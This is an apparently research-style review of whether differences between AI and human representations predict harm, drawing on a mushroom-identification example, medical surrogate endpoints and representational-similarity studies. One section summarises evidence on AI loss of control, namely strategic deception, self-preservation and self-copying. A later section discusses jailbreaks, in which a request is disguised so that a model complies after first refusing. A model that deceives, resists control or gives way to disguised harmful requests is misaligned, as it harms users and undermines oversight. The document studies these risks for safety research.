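The six premises describe the most direct route from a gap to harm, in which a model behaves wrongly on unfamiliar inputs. Model S fails this way when someone photographs a destroying angel on a lawn. A gap can also lead to harm through training or through the people who supervise the system, and those routes need different premises.

Training generalises in unintended ways when a model applies a lesson according to its own groupings instead of the developer's. Suppose a developer corrects model S by training it to call destroying angels poisonous, using photographs of them among dead leaves. S may then call every mushroom among dead leaves poisonous, including edible chanterelles, but fail to call destroying angels on grass poisonous. A related worry is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model pursues an undesired goal that happened to produce good results in training.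 *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that this can happen even when the developers specified the goal correctly.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, give the best evidence here that a model's own organisation influences how the effects of training spread. They trained four open models on one value at a time, using 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave. They then tested the models in 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict, to measure how far training on one value shifted a model's choices on the others.

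Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the shifts from how similar the values were. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a correlation of 0.05 with the actual shifts, which makes it almost useless for prediction. Similarity between the model's activations as it applied each value to examples had a correlation of 0.45, where the highest possible for any method of this kind was about 0.89. A developer who reads the descriptions and expects training to spread to the values that sound alike may well be surprised.

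The study supports the idea that a model's representations affect what training does, but not yet the idea that their distance from human representations matters. A program compared the descriptions, and people might have made better predictions. The researchers also did not test whether models with representations further from people's generalise in more harmful ways.

On the third route, overseers misread the system, which can cause harm even when the system is right. Model T answers 1,980 of the 2,000 disputed photographs correctly. Suppose half of those answers are warnings that an innocent-looking mushroom is deadly, and foragers overrule 5% of the warnings because the mushroom looks fine. Foragers will then eat about 50 deadly mushrooms, and the table includes none of these cases. This route requires people to have false expectations about the app, but it doesn't require them to sort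 more safely than the app does, since here the human way of sorting is the dangerous one. A forager who knows that T sorts by toxicity may use it very well, despite the distance between its way of sorting and the human one.

Explanations can make such misreadings worse. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues' review *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which shares its title with Bean and colleagues' review, lists inaccurate explanations of a model's behaviour as a hazard because they mislead users. Developers can misread a model too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A conceptual gap could contribute to loss of control, but the accuracy of developers' predictions would be a direct measure of it.

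### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Finding out whether a drug prevents deaths can take years, so medical researchers often measure something that changes sooner. These measurements, called surrogate endpoints, stand in for how patients feel, function or survive, and researchers expect them to predict benefit or harm (Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*). A distance score that stands in for harm in deployment would have the same role.

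Some surrogates work, such as blood pressure. Lowering a patient's high blood pressure brings no immediate benefit, but many trials have shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) therefore states that trials of new blood-pressure drugs need only show a fall in blood pressure.

Other surrogates fail badly. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The CAST trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in 1,498 patients. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the investigators stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of death. The review also criticizes doctors for later applying the finding to patients quite unlike those in the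 trial. Evidence for or against a surrogate applies only to cases like those it came from.

Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways this can happen. The treatment may harm patients through a path that bypasses the surrogate. An unmeasured factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some patients and the outcome in others.

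The paradox can also occur with the mushroom app. Suppose a developer turns model T into model L by retraining it to group mushrooms as ordinary people do. Its distance from people falls from 1.66 to 0.06, but the number of uncaught errors rises from 4 to 120. This could happen even if mushroom apps that were closer to people by this measure tended to be safer.

### What Prentice's criteria would require of a distance score

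In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. A surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Weir and Taylor set out the conditions that follow from this. Prentice wrote them for the rate at which patients suffer some event over time. For a distance score, let D be the distance, H harm in use, and Z the version of the model. The two main conditions become

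P(H | D, Z) = P(H | D) and P(H | D) ≠ P(H).

The equation on the left means that, at a given distance, the probability of harm is the same for every version of the model. The equation on the right means that the probability of harm varies with distance. Prentice also required that a treatment effect on the surrogate come with a change in the average risk of the true endpoint. A change to the model that alters its distance would therefore have to change the average harm.

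The mushroom apps fail the condition on the left by a wide margin. T and S are nearly the same distance from people, but one lets through 4 errors and the other 600. To meet it, a distance score would have to capture every way a change to a model affects harm, including changes to its speed, price and on-screen warnings.

Few medical surrogates could pass either. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for people who plan trials, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. Many statisticians now ask only whether, across many trials, treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome.

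In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), of Spotify, applies this question to AI products. A company scores each change to its system in offline tests and wants to know which changes it can release without an experiment on users. To decide, it needs a record of how each past change affected both the test score and users. Schultzberg proves that the relationship between the two effects across changes can hold without Prentice's condition holding within each trial, and vice versa. In data on 183 past interventions from the website Upworthy, the relationship was weak, even though both effects had been measured precisely. Schultzberg's decision rule would have required an experiment for all 183 interventions.

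Nobody has a comparable record for representational distance and harm, and compiling one would be hard. Noise alone can make a useful surrogate look poor. If R² is the share of variation in the true effects on harm that the true effects on distance explain, then the observed share is about

κ_D × κ_H × R²,

where each κ is the proportion of variation in the measured effects that is real. In Schultzberg's worked example, the values are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, so a true share of 60% appears as only 24%. Serious harms are rare, so κ_H would probably be much lower than 0.5.

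A company that acts on a surrogate also stops learning whether the surrogate works. If it holds back every model beyond a certain distance, it will never find out which of them would have been harmless. Schultzberg proposes sending a random fraction of such decisions to an experiment anyway. That is reasonable for a music recommendation app, but few people would accept it for a model that might help someone build a weapon. For the most dangerous uses, a company might have to rely on limited trials or on evidence from milder harms.

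In medicine, too, people can easily rely on a surrogate more than the evidence justifies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists more than 200 surrogates it has accepted or would accept, without stating how strong the evidence for each one is. A review of 15 FDA validation studies for cancer drugs found a strong correlation between surrogate and survival in only one. Drug developers nevertheless treat the list as a guide to what the agency will accept.

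### Chains of proxies

A distance score is several steps removed from harm. Researchers want to prevent injuries, so they look for errors that cause them, concepts that might lead to the errors, activations that might encode the concepts, and finally a score that compares the activations with volunteers' answers. Suppose the relationships among these five quantities are linear, each quantity correlates at 0.7 with the next, and each depends on earlier ones only through the one immediately before it. The correlation between the score and the injuries is then 0.7⁴, or about 0.24.

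Yu and colleagues found a shorter version of the same problem in the 210 benchmarks they reviewed. They describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which researchers turn an abstract idea of safety into test scenarios and then reduce the scenarios to outputs and scores. About 68% of the benchmarks used single exchanges with a model, unlike most real use. About 79% relied mainly or only on pass or fail rates, which ignore how serious a failure is. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a score for toxic language need not halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the two are related. For the same reason, halving a representational distance need not halve the harm.

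Rismani and colleagues came to a similar conclusion after collecting 791 measures of fairness, privacy, transparency and other ethical principles from 257 papers. They found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model, to harm that users experienced. Only about 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. A measurement taken inside a model can still help explain why a system causes harm, even if it cannot predict how much.

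Removing steps from the argument between a measured gap and a deployment risk helps more than refining the measurement. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing pre-release test results with what happens after release, then revising the tests. For instance, if monitoring showed that programmers often misunderstand and misapply working code, developers could test whether the code is easy to read as well as whether it runs. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that some gaps between testing and use will remain however good a benchmark is, and that only data on real outcomes can close them.

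### Judging the evidence claim by claim

Another way to check a long argument is to start from its claim and ask whether each study supports it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* does this for eight properties that might help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the review's authors rated 19 studies for construct validity, content validity and external validity (whether the result holds outside the experiment). They rated a study separately for each property it covered, which made 25 assessments in all.

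Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" rating made the evidence speculative. If most ratings were "proceed with caution", the study made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on its findings. The study made a property highly plausible or highly implausible only if most ratings were "reasonable".

Overall, the reviewers judged loss of control to be "weakly plausible". None of the 25 assessments rated a study's external validity as "reasonable". Only one study covered goal misgeneralisation, and the reviewers thought the behaviour in it might have been random or inconsistent. The only study strong enough for a "highly" rating found evidence against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.

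"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean a low probability. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, well behind today's, so it provides little evidence about what current models can do. It also points out that high external validity may be out of reach for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible researcher would let a model copy itself across the internet as a test. The ratings are partly subjective, and the reviewers favoured influential studies, which probably report striking results more often than other studies. This selection would tend to make the evidence look stronger than it is.

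The claim that model S's distance from people will lead to foragers being poisoned would be speculative on the same scale. It depends on all six premises, and a rank correlation over four mushrooms is relevant to the first at most.

Mukundan and colleagues also recommend that an institution state what will follow if the evidence for a claim fails, such as a narrower permitted use. A more useful claim about S would be that it often gives wrong answers when a species is shown against an unusual background. Somebody with a camera and a mycologist's help could check that in a week. If true, it would justify withdrawing the app without any measurement of how much S differs from people.

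## Whether different representations imply different behaviour

Tests on photographs with unusual backgrounds show how the mushroom app behaves on those photographs. A developer might hope to infer its behaviour on all other photographs from its representation. Two systems with the same representation can do the same tasks equally well, but systems with different representations may also behave identically, at least for a while. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) make both statements precise in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*.

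### Functional and representational similarity

Let X be the input, such as a photograph of a mushroom, and let Z₁ and Z₂ be two systems' representations of it. Let Y be the correct answer to a task, such as whether the mushroom is poisonous. The definitions use conditional mutual information, I(A; B | C), which is the average number of bits that someone who already knows C would learn about B from being told A.

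Z₁ and Z₂ are functionally similar for the task Y if

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = 0 and I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0.

In other words, neither representation adds any information about the answer to the other. They are representationally similar if the same is true of the whole input:

I(Z₂; X | Z₁) = 0 and I(Z₁; X | Z₂) = 0.

Both definitions concern what information a representation contains, whereas RSA and CKA also depend on how the system arranges it. Under these definitions, stretching or even encrypting a representation makes no difference as long as someone with the right key could reverse the change.

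Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answer is a fixed function of the input, Y = f(X). The proof is short:

1. If I(Z₂; X | Z₁) = 0, then someone who knows Z₁ gives each possible input x the same probability after learning Z₂ as before: P(X = x | Z₁, Z₂) = P(X = x | Z₁).
2. The probability of an answer y is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs for which y is correct. Learning Z₂ changes none of these, so it does not change their sum: P(Y = y | Z₁, Z₂) = P(Y = y | Z₁). Hence I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = 0.
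3. Swapping Z₁ and Z₂ gives the other half of the definition.

The same reasoning applies to any detailed task and a coarser task whose answer it determines. If two apps' representations are functionally similar for naming a mushroom's species, they are also functionally similar for telling whether it is poisonous, because the species determines that. Reconstructing the entire input is the most detailed task possible, and representational similarity is functional similarity for that task.

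### A counterexample with shape and colour

The converse is false. Suppose mushroom caps are domed or flat and pale or dark, with all four combinations equally common. App 1's representation keeps shape and colour, while app 2's keeps only shape. The table shows the best accuracy anyone could get from each representation.

| Task | App 1 | App 2 | Information app 1 adds to app 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
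| Is the cap domed? | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |
| Is it both domed and pale? | 100% | 75% | 0.5 bits |
| Is it pale? | 100% | 50% | 1 bit |

The two representations are functionally similar for the question about shape, and no test of shape could distinguish them. They are not representationally similar, because app 1 contains one more bit of information about the mushroom. App 2 performs worse on tasks that involve colour.

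If app 1 represents shape and colour equally strongly, the CKA between the two apps is 0.71 whatever the user's task, because the formula does not include the task. CKA is also symmetric, so it cannot show that app 2 is the one missing something.

Suppose the developer sells app 2 in a region where ignoring colour does no harm, because every domed mushroom is edible and every flat one is deadly. If the developer then expands to a region where a deadly species differs from an edible one only in colour, app 2 can only guess between them. Retraining its final layer would not help, because the representation does not include colour. The model has not changed, but the gap has become dangerous because, in terms of the six premises, it now concerns a distinction that matters in use.

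Changing the photographs can have the same effect as changing the task. One of the mushroom apps sorts by pine needles and the other by the sac at the base of the stem. The two representations are functionally similar in woods where the edible species always grows among pine needles and the deadly one never does, because either cue gives the right answer. They are not functionally similar on photographs from a garden, where pine needles no longer distinguish the two species.

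Almudévar and Ortega used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 narrow classes that form 20 broad groups, to test how task detail affects the similarity between networks. They kept the networks' representations fixed and changed only the task. Pairs of networks were almost always at least as similar for the broad groups as for the narrow classes. The rare exceptions occurred where both similarity scores were nearly perfect, and the researchers attribute them to noise in training.

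### From the theorem to measured scores

The theorem assumes exact equivalence, which two separately trained networks will rarely have. Even a high similarity score can leave out something important. In the earlier example of variance bias, the CKA was 0.995 but reflected none of the app's information about poison.

The theorem also assumes ideal readouts, which are final steps that extract everything the representation contains about the answer. Two apps could have identical representations and still disagree about every mushroom if one app's final layer had its labels reversed. When the final layers do not explain why two networks disagree, the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) suggests using the disagreement to check distance scores, because a score that shows no difference at any layer has failed to detect one.

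Almudévar and Ortega measured functional similarity by model stitching. They joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained adapter, then divided the stitched network's accuracy by the second network's own accuracy. They did this in both directions and kept the lower ratio. Their representational score was the share of variance in one representation that a simple mapping could predict from the other, again using the lower value from the two directions. This score would be 0.5 for apps 1 and 2, because shape predicts nothing about colour.

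In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image networks, the chance that the accuracy ratio exceeded 0.95 approached 1 as the representational score approached 1. But the ratio was often above 0.95 even when the score was low. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two networks will perform differently. This probably applies to common distance scores too, since CKA and RSA closely tracked one version of the representational score (R² of 0.94 and 0.91).

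The study compares only image classifiers of the same broad type. It includes no transformers and does not compare networks with people. Two networks trained on the same labels have had to learn the same distinctions, so they may well share more task information than a network and a person do.

Perfect stitching in both directions is also a weaker condition than functional similarity, though Almudévar and Ortega treat the two as equivalent. Suppose two apps are each right on 90% of photographs and their errors are independent. A stitched app could also be right on 90%, which gives a perfect ratio. Yet each representation adds information to the other, since someone who saw the two apps disagree about a mushroom would know to be careful. The proof above does not depend on stitching, so this weakness affects only the measurements.

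*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) reports more extreme cases, in which networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data were successfully stitched together, and even clustered random noise was stitched into networks trained to recognise images. Presumably an adapter can succeed by learning which cluster corresponds to which class, even if the clusters contain no other information. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes such results to the fact that ordinary stitching ignores which input changes have no effect on each network. A change to the stem, for example, has no effect on the pine-needle app. The high ratios in Almudévar and Ortega's study therefore show that stitched networks can be about as accurate as the originals, but not that the originals use the same cues.

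### The same answers from an elephant

How different can two representations be if the networks give identical answers? Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out exactly for simple networks with two layers of weights. The representation of an input x is h = W₁x, and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, a researcher can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same because

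W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

but the representation changes from h to Qh. For instance, amplifying the mushroom app's toxicity signal tenfold and dividing the weights that read it by ten would leave every answer as it was.

Braun and colleagues arranged a network's representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs. They then adjusted a more realistic network, which recognises handwritten digits, until its activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. Its answers on the whole training set stayed the same.

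Nobody would get an elephant by accident, so the researchers also asked what would push a network towards a representation that reflects its task. In the simple networks, neither accuracy on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs was enough. Robustness to noise in the weights was, because such noise adds an error proportional to

‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

apart from a constant, where H is the table of all the activations. Take one signal of strength 1, read by a weight of 1. Its contribution is 1 + 1 = 2. After the signal grows tenfold and the weight shrinks tenfold, the contribution is 100 + 0.01, so small errors in the weights do far more damage.

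All networks that minimise this quantity for a given task and set of inputs have the same pairwise similarities between items, so RSA compares them reliably. Networks that minimise the total size of their weights also share a single pattern of similarities, but it is generally a different one. RSA can therefore report a gap between two economical networks that do exactly the same thing. Ordinary training seems to favour economical solutions, which is some reason to expect representations to reflect tasks in practice, but not a reason to assume that a brain and a network have arrived at the same kind of solution.

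### What a similarity score implies about decodable information

Scores such as CKA are precisely related to what a system could be used for. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) imagine assigning every item a random target number. For each of the two systems being compared, they find the best linear readout, a weighted sum of activations that tracks the targets, with a penalty on large weights. Linear CKA is the average agreement between the two readouts over all such targets, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Strong signals affect CKA more because a readout can use them with small weights. Penalising the size of the readout's output instead gives a version of canonical correlation analysis, which ignores signal strength.

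With apps 1 and 2, the readouts agree perfectly when the target is shape and not at all when it is colour. The CKA of 0.71 combines these two results. A safety team seldom cares about an average over random targets, most of which correspond to no question anyone would ask. It could instead choose a target z, such as the toxicity of each mushroom, and compute the agreement for that target alone, which is proportional to

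zᵀKMz,

where K and M are the two tables of dot products from the CKA formula. Harvey and colleagues also show how to find the targets on which two systems agree most and least.

They prove that if the Procrustes distance between two suitably scaled representations is small, their readouts must agree closely on average. But readouts can also agree closely when the distance is large, especially if the difference between the systems is spread over many dimensions. This helps explain the one-way relationship between Procrustes and CKA scores that Cloos and colleagues found. These results concern only linear readouts, and a model's later layers may use information that no linear readout can extract.

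Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compare systems on one decision at a time. For two categories, such as boats and cars, they find the direction in each system's activations that best separates them. They then record each picture's position along that direction and correlate the positions between systems. The correlation measures whether both systems place the same boats slightly closer to the cars, and it is not affected by differences that are irrelevant to the decision.

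The average correlation between 43 image networks and the visual cortex of two monkeys was 0.29, compared with 0.57 between the monkeys. More accurate networks resembled the monkeys less (r = −0.70). The comparison used only two monkeys, with 100 recorded neurons each, and the method assumes a good linear readout, which the animals may not use. Still, the result suggests that at least some of the differences between networks and brains are relevant to the task.

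### Whether two systems make the same mistakes

Error alignment is closer to behaviour, because it compares the mistakes two systems make and needs no access to their representations. The usual measure is error consistency,

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Here c_obs is the share of items that both systems get right or both get wrong, p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose an app and a forager each judge 90% of photographs correctly, so that c_exp is 0.82. Then κ is 1 if they misjudge exactly the same photographs, 0 if their errors are independent, and −0.11 if they never misjudge the same photograph.

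Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 80 black silhouettes of things like bears and bicycles that ten people had already tried to identify. 34 models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the average error consistency between two people (0.49). The median for the other 30 was 78% of that level. A model can therefore outperform people while making mistakes on different pictures. The study can't rank individual models precisely, because it used only 80 pictures and error consistency between pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81.

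The gap may depend on the topic. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and 46 open-weight language models answered everyday questions about cause and effect. Changing a single word could make a question much easier or harder, often for both people and models. This similarity in behaviour does not show that people and models represent the problems in the same way.

Error consistency also doesn't account for which wrong answer a system gives. If the app calls a destroying angel a field mushroom and a forager calls it a jack-o'-lantern, both are wrong, but only the app's answer would lead anyone to eat it. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes misclassification agreement, which measures how often, beyond chance, two systems choose the same wrong answer on the items they both get wrong.

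Xu and colleagues found that both error measures were strongly correlated with CKA within a given dataset. This would make errors an easy substitute for representational distance, but the finding comes only from pairs of machines, because the researchers had no recordings of human brain activity. They also warn that error measures may be unreliable when systems are nearly perfect, since there are few errors to compare. Qian and colleagues' method has an advantage in such cases because it uses every picture, not just the mistakes.

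Xu and colleagues argue that models whose errors resemble people's are more trustworthy, but this is doubtful when a person is checking the model's work. In the example with 90% accuracy, the app and the forager are both wrong about 10% of photographs if their errors coincide, 1% if their errors are independent, and none if their errors never overlap. A forager who judges every photograph independently, and leaves the mushroom alone whenever the app disagrees, is therefore safer with an app that makes different mistakes. But a forager who checks only the photographs that look difficult may be less safe with such an app, because it will sometimes fail on the ones that look easy.

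## Experiments on human-like representations and safety

If more human-like representations make a model safer, models that have them should fail less often, and training a model to have them should reduce its failures. Since 2023, researchers have tested both predictions. Comparing existing models gives weaker evidence, because other differences between the models could explain the result. Retraining a model and testing it again gives stronger evidence, though the training may change more than how human-like its representations are.

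### Few-shot learning and a U-shaped curve

A 16th-century alchemist would learn little from a modern chemist's demonstration, because the two of them think about substances in such different ways. With this example, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, introduce a theory of how much a student can learn from a teacher whose concepts differ. The teacher describes a new object by comparing it with familiar ones. A forager might tell the mushroom app, for instance, that a new species is more like a chanterelle than like a field mushroom. Let ε be the share of such comparisons on which teacher and student disagree. Each answer then gives the student at most

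C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information. If the two never disagree, C is 1. If they disagree on 10% of comparisons, C is 0.53, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers. At 50%, C is zero and the student learns nothing. At 90%, however, C is 0.53 again, because a student who knows that most answers come out reversed can simply reverse them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve. Students who agree with the teacher very often or very rarely learn from a few examples, and students in between learn slowly.

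Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how closely 491 image models matched more than 425,000 similarity judgements by 1,200 people. They tested how well each model learned new categories from 1 to 80 examples per category (few-shot learning) and measured the models' accuracy on three sets of difficult pictures. The table gives average accuracy for three groups of five models, chosen by the Pearson correlation between each model's similarities and people's.

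| Pictures | Five most human-like | Five nearest the average | Five least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The most human-like models were the most robust by a wide margin, but the moderately human-like ones were the least robust. A safety team that rejected the least human-like models would have kept some that were less robust than those it rejected.

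The groups are small, and the top five may simply be good models in general. Across all 491 models, after controlling for accuracy on ordinary photographs, robustness had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.24 with the squared distance of a model's score for similarity to people from the average. Because the distance is squared, an unusually low score counts as much as an unusually high one. The largest correlation accounts for about 6% of the variance in robustness. The same measure accounted for about 20% of the variance in learning from a single example when the new pictures resembled those used to measure similarity to people. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits.

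The curve also supports the theory less than it seems to. The theory puts the bottom of the U at 50% agreement, roughly what a random arrangement of the objects would give, so a model on the left arm would have to be worse than random. Sucholutsky and Griffiths instead looked for a U centred on the average model. Models of the same family also tended to have similar scores. All the BEiT models, for example, had very low similarity to people and were very good at few-shot learning. A few families like this could produce the left arm for reasons unrelated to the theory.

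Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that matching human representations is often sufficient but not necessary for robustness and few-shot learning. The BEiT models are good evidence that it is not necessary for few-shot learning. To show that it is sufficient, an experiment would have to make a model more human-like while changing as little else as possible.

### Learning what people think is wrong

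Robustness to sketches concerns errors on unfamiliar inputs, the most direct route to harm. Harm can also arise through training, when a model draws the wrong lesson from a correction. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) studied this problem in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They imagine a household robot that is penalized for stealing candy. Its owner would want it to conclude that other thefts are wrong too, without trying them first.

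In the experiments, an agent predicts how people will rate a new action based on its similarity to actions they have already rated. In the simplest case, with one past action, the prediction is k × y, where y is the rating of that action and k is the similarity between the two actions, from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent got −10 for stealing candy. If it represents stealing a bicycle as very similar (k = 0.9), it predicts −9 and doesn't steal the bicycle. If it represents the two as almost unrelated (k = 0.1), it predicts −1 and may well steal it.

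Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate how moral each one was from 0 to 100. They also asked people how similar the actions were, and obtained similarities for the same actions from a range of language models. They then gave each model's similarities to a simple learning agent, which could not change them. For 1,000 rounds, the agent chose among 25 of the actions and received a reward close to the average human rating. Afterwards it chose among the other 25 without feedback.

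On the new actions, agents with more human-like similarities did better. Human-likeness had a correlation of 0.63 with average reward and −0.69 with the number of bad choices (actions rated below 50). The similarities between old and new actions mattered most, as a mathematical analysis in the paper had predicted. Every model's performance improved when Wynn and colleagues moved its similarities step by step towards people's, which is better evidence than a comparison of existing models.

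The claim that human-like agents are also safer while they learn has weaker support. For morality, the correlation between human-likeness and bad choices during learning was +0.14, so the more human-like agents made slightly more of them. The correlation was −0.12 when Wynn and colleagues counted only similarities among the actions available at that stage, which suggests no clear effect. When they repeated the experiment with ratings of nine other qualities, the correlation on the full list of actions was also positive for compassion, integrity and loyalty, but negative for the other six, including fairness and honesty.

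People may also judge two actions similar partly because both are wrong, in which case an agent with human-like similarities has moral information before it gets any feedback. In a control experiment where the reward was the number of characters in the description, the human similarities were no longer the best choice, which is consistent with this worry but doesn't settle it.

The agents were also much simpler than a chatbot. When nine chat models instead read the descriptions and chose for themselves, the correlations shrank to 0.10 for reward and −0.16 for bad choices. Most of the chat models averaged less than one bad choice, so a better representation could have helped only a little. Wynn and colleagues suggest that a harder task may be necessary.

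### Training image models towards human judgements

A developer can also change a model's representations directly, usually by training it on people's odd-one-out choices. If people shown a lizard, a dog and a fern pick out the fern, training moves the model's representations of the two animals closer together and the fern's away from them. A large model needs a great many of these choices, but people can supply only a limited number.

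Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, got around this with a teacher model, a large image model whose representation they adjusted to fit an existing set of human choices. The teacher then predicted people's choices 61.7% of the time, close to the ceiling of 66.7% set by disagreement among people. They used the teacher to label new sets of three photographs and trained other image models to reproduce its answers and its confidence in them.

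The training had the largest effect on broad distinctions. When the three pictures came from very different categories, the original models picked the same odd one out as most people in 36% to 57% of cases, and the trained models did so in 66% to 69%. One of the original models placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their similar texture, colour or background, while its trained version placed them with other animals. The original model's error resembles model S's problem with mushrooms on grass.

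The retrained models were generally better at other tasks too. Learning from a single example improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy on the photographs that fool most models rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Accuracy also rose on tests whose pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, such as different breeds of dog. By contrast, the gaze training described earlier did not change an image model's robustness. Changing how a model groups things may therefore improve robustness more than changing which parts of an image it attends to, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

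*BIRD* gives a reason to doubt that the improvement comes from resembling people. It describes a method that copies the structure of one model's representations into another, without using human similarity judgements as a target. When the first model was robust, the second became more robust, beating the next best method by up to 18%. The first model could be 25 times smaller than the second. A well-organised representation may therefore help whether or not it comes from human judgements. A direct test would train one copy of a model towards human similarities and another towards equally orderly similarities that people do not share, then compare the two.

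These projects should also test the model on new items, since it could learn the human answers for the training items without reorganising anything else. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025), which applies a similar method to short clips of people interacting, held back 50 clips from all the training choices.

### Moral categories in language models

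*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that bears most directly on AI safety. It starts from a familiar weakness of chatbots, which may refuse a harmful request and then comply when somebody disguises it in a way that most people would see through. Li and colleagues think people see through the disguise because they organise a concept around its central cases and judge a new case by how close it is to those. A model without this structure might learn which requests to refuse without learning what they have in common.

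The researchers first examined moral concepts in 23 language models. Many models failed to separate opposed moral categories, or to represent which cases were more typical within a category. Larger models and models at later stages of alignment training had the same problems. This is consistent with Shani and colleagues' finding that models only weakly match human judgments of typicality for everyday objects.

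They then trained models on 251,334 human moral annotations in two ways. The standard method trained the model to give the annotators' answers. The new method, representational similarity optimisation, trained the model's internal representations to match how people had categorised the cases, without telling the model what to answer. Both methods used the same annotations, so a difference in the results cannot come from one model having received more or better information about morality.

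| | Training on answers | Training on representations |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit moral judgements | Learned the intended judgements | Smaller improvement |
| Structure of moral categories | Largely unchanged | Closer to people's |
| Resistance to disguised harmful requests | Worse | Better |

The improvement in resistance held across model sizes, sets of test questions and types of attack. The experiment is the best evidence so far that a gap in representations can matter for safety, because the researchers changed the representations and a safety-relevant behaviour changed with them. It bears on the routes through unfamiliar inputs and through training, because the standard method taught the model the right answers in a form that did not carry over to disguised requests. That result resembles the surrogate paradox in medicine, with correct moral judgements as the surrogate, because a developer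 who tracked only those judgements would have preferred the training that made the model easier to attack.

The experiment supports a training method more than it supports a warning score. Support for a warning score would require evidence that, among models not trained this way, those with less human-like moral categories are easier to attack. The comparison between the two methods also cannot separate the benefit of human categories from the benefit of orderly ones, a problem that applies to the image models too. And resistance to disguised requests in a test is only indirect evidence that a model would cause less harm in use.

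Training on behaviour does not always make models more vulnerable, either. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), attacks did less damage to a 27-billion-parameter model's ethical scores after moral training by reinforcement learning, with the average damage falling from 0.162 to 0.031. Li and colleagues' result may therefore depend on the kind of training as well as on whether it targets answers or representations.

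Researchers also disagree about how human-like language models' moral concepts are. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' representations robustly match people's moral perceptions, and that models acquire this match from text before any alignment training. The study uses Moral Foundations Theory from psychology, which divides moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority.

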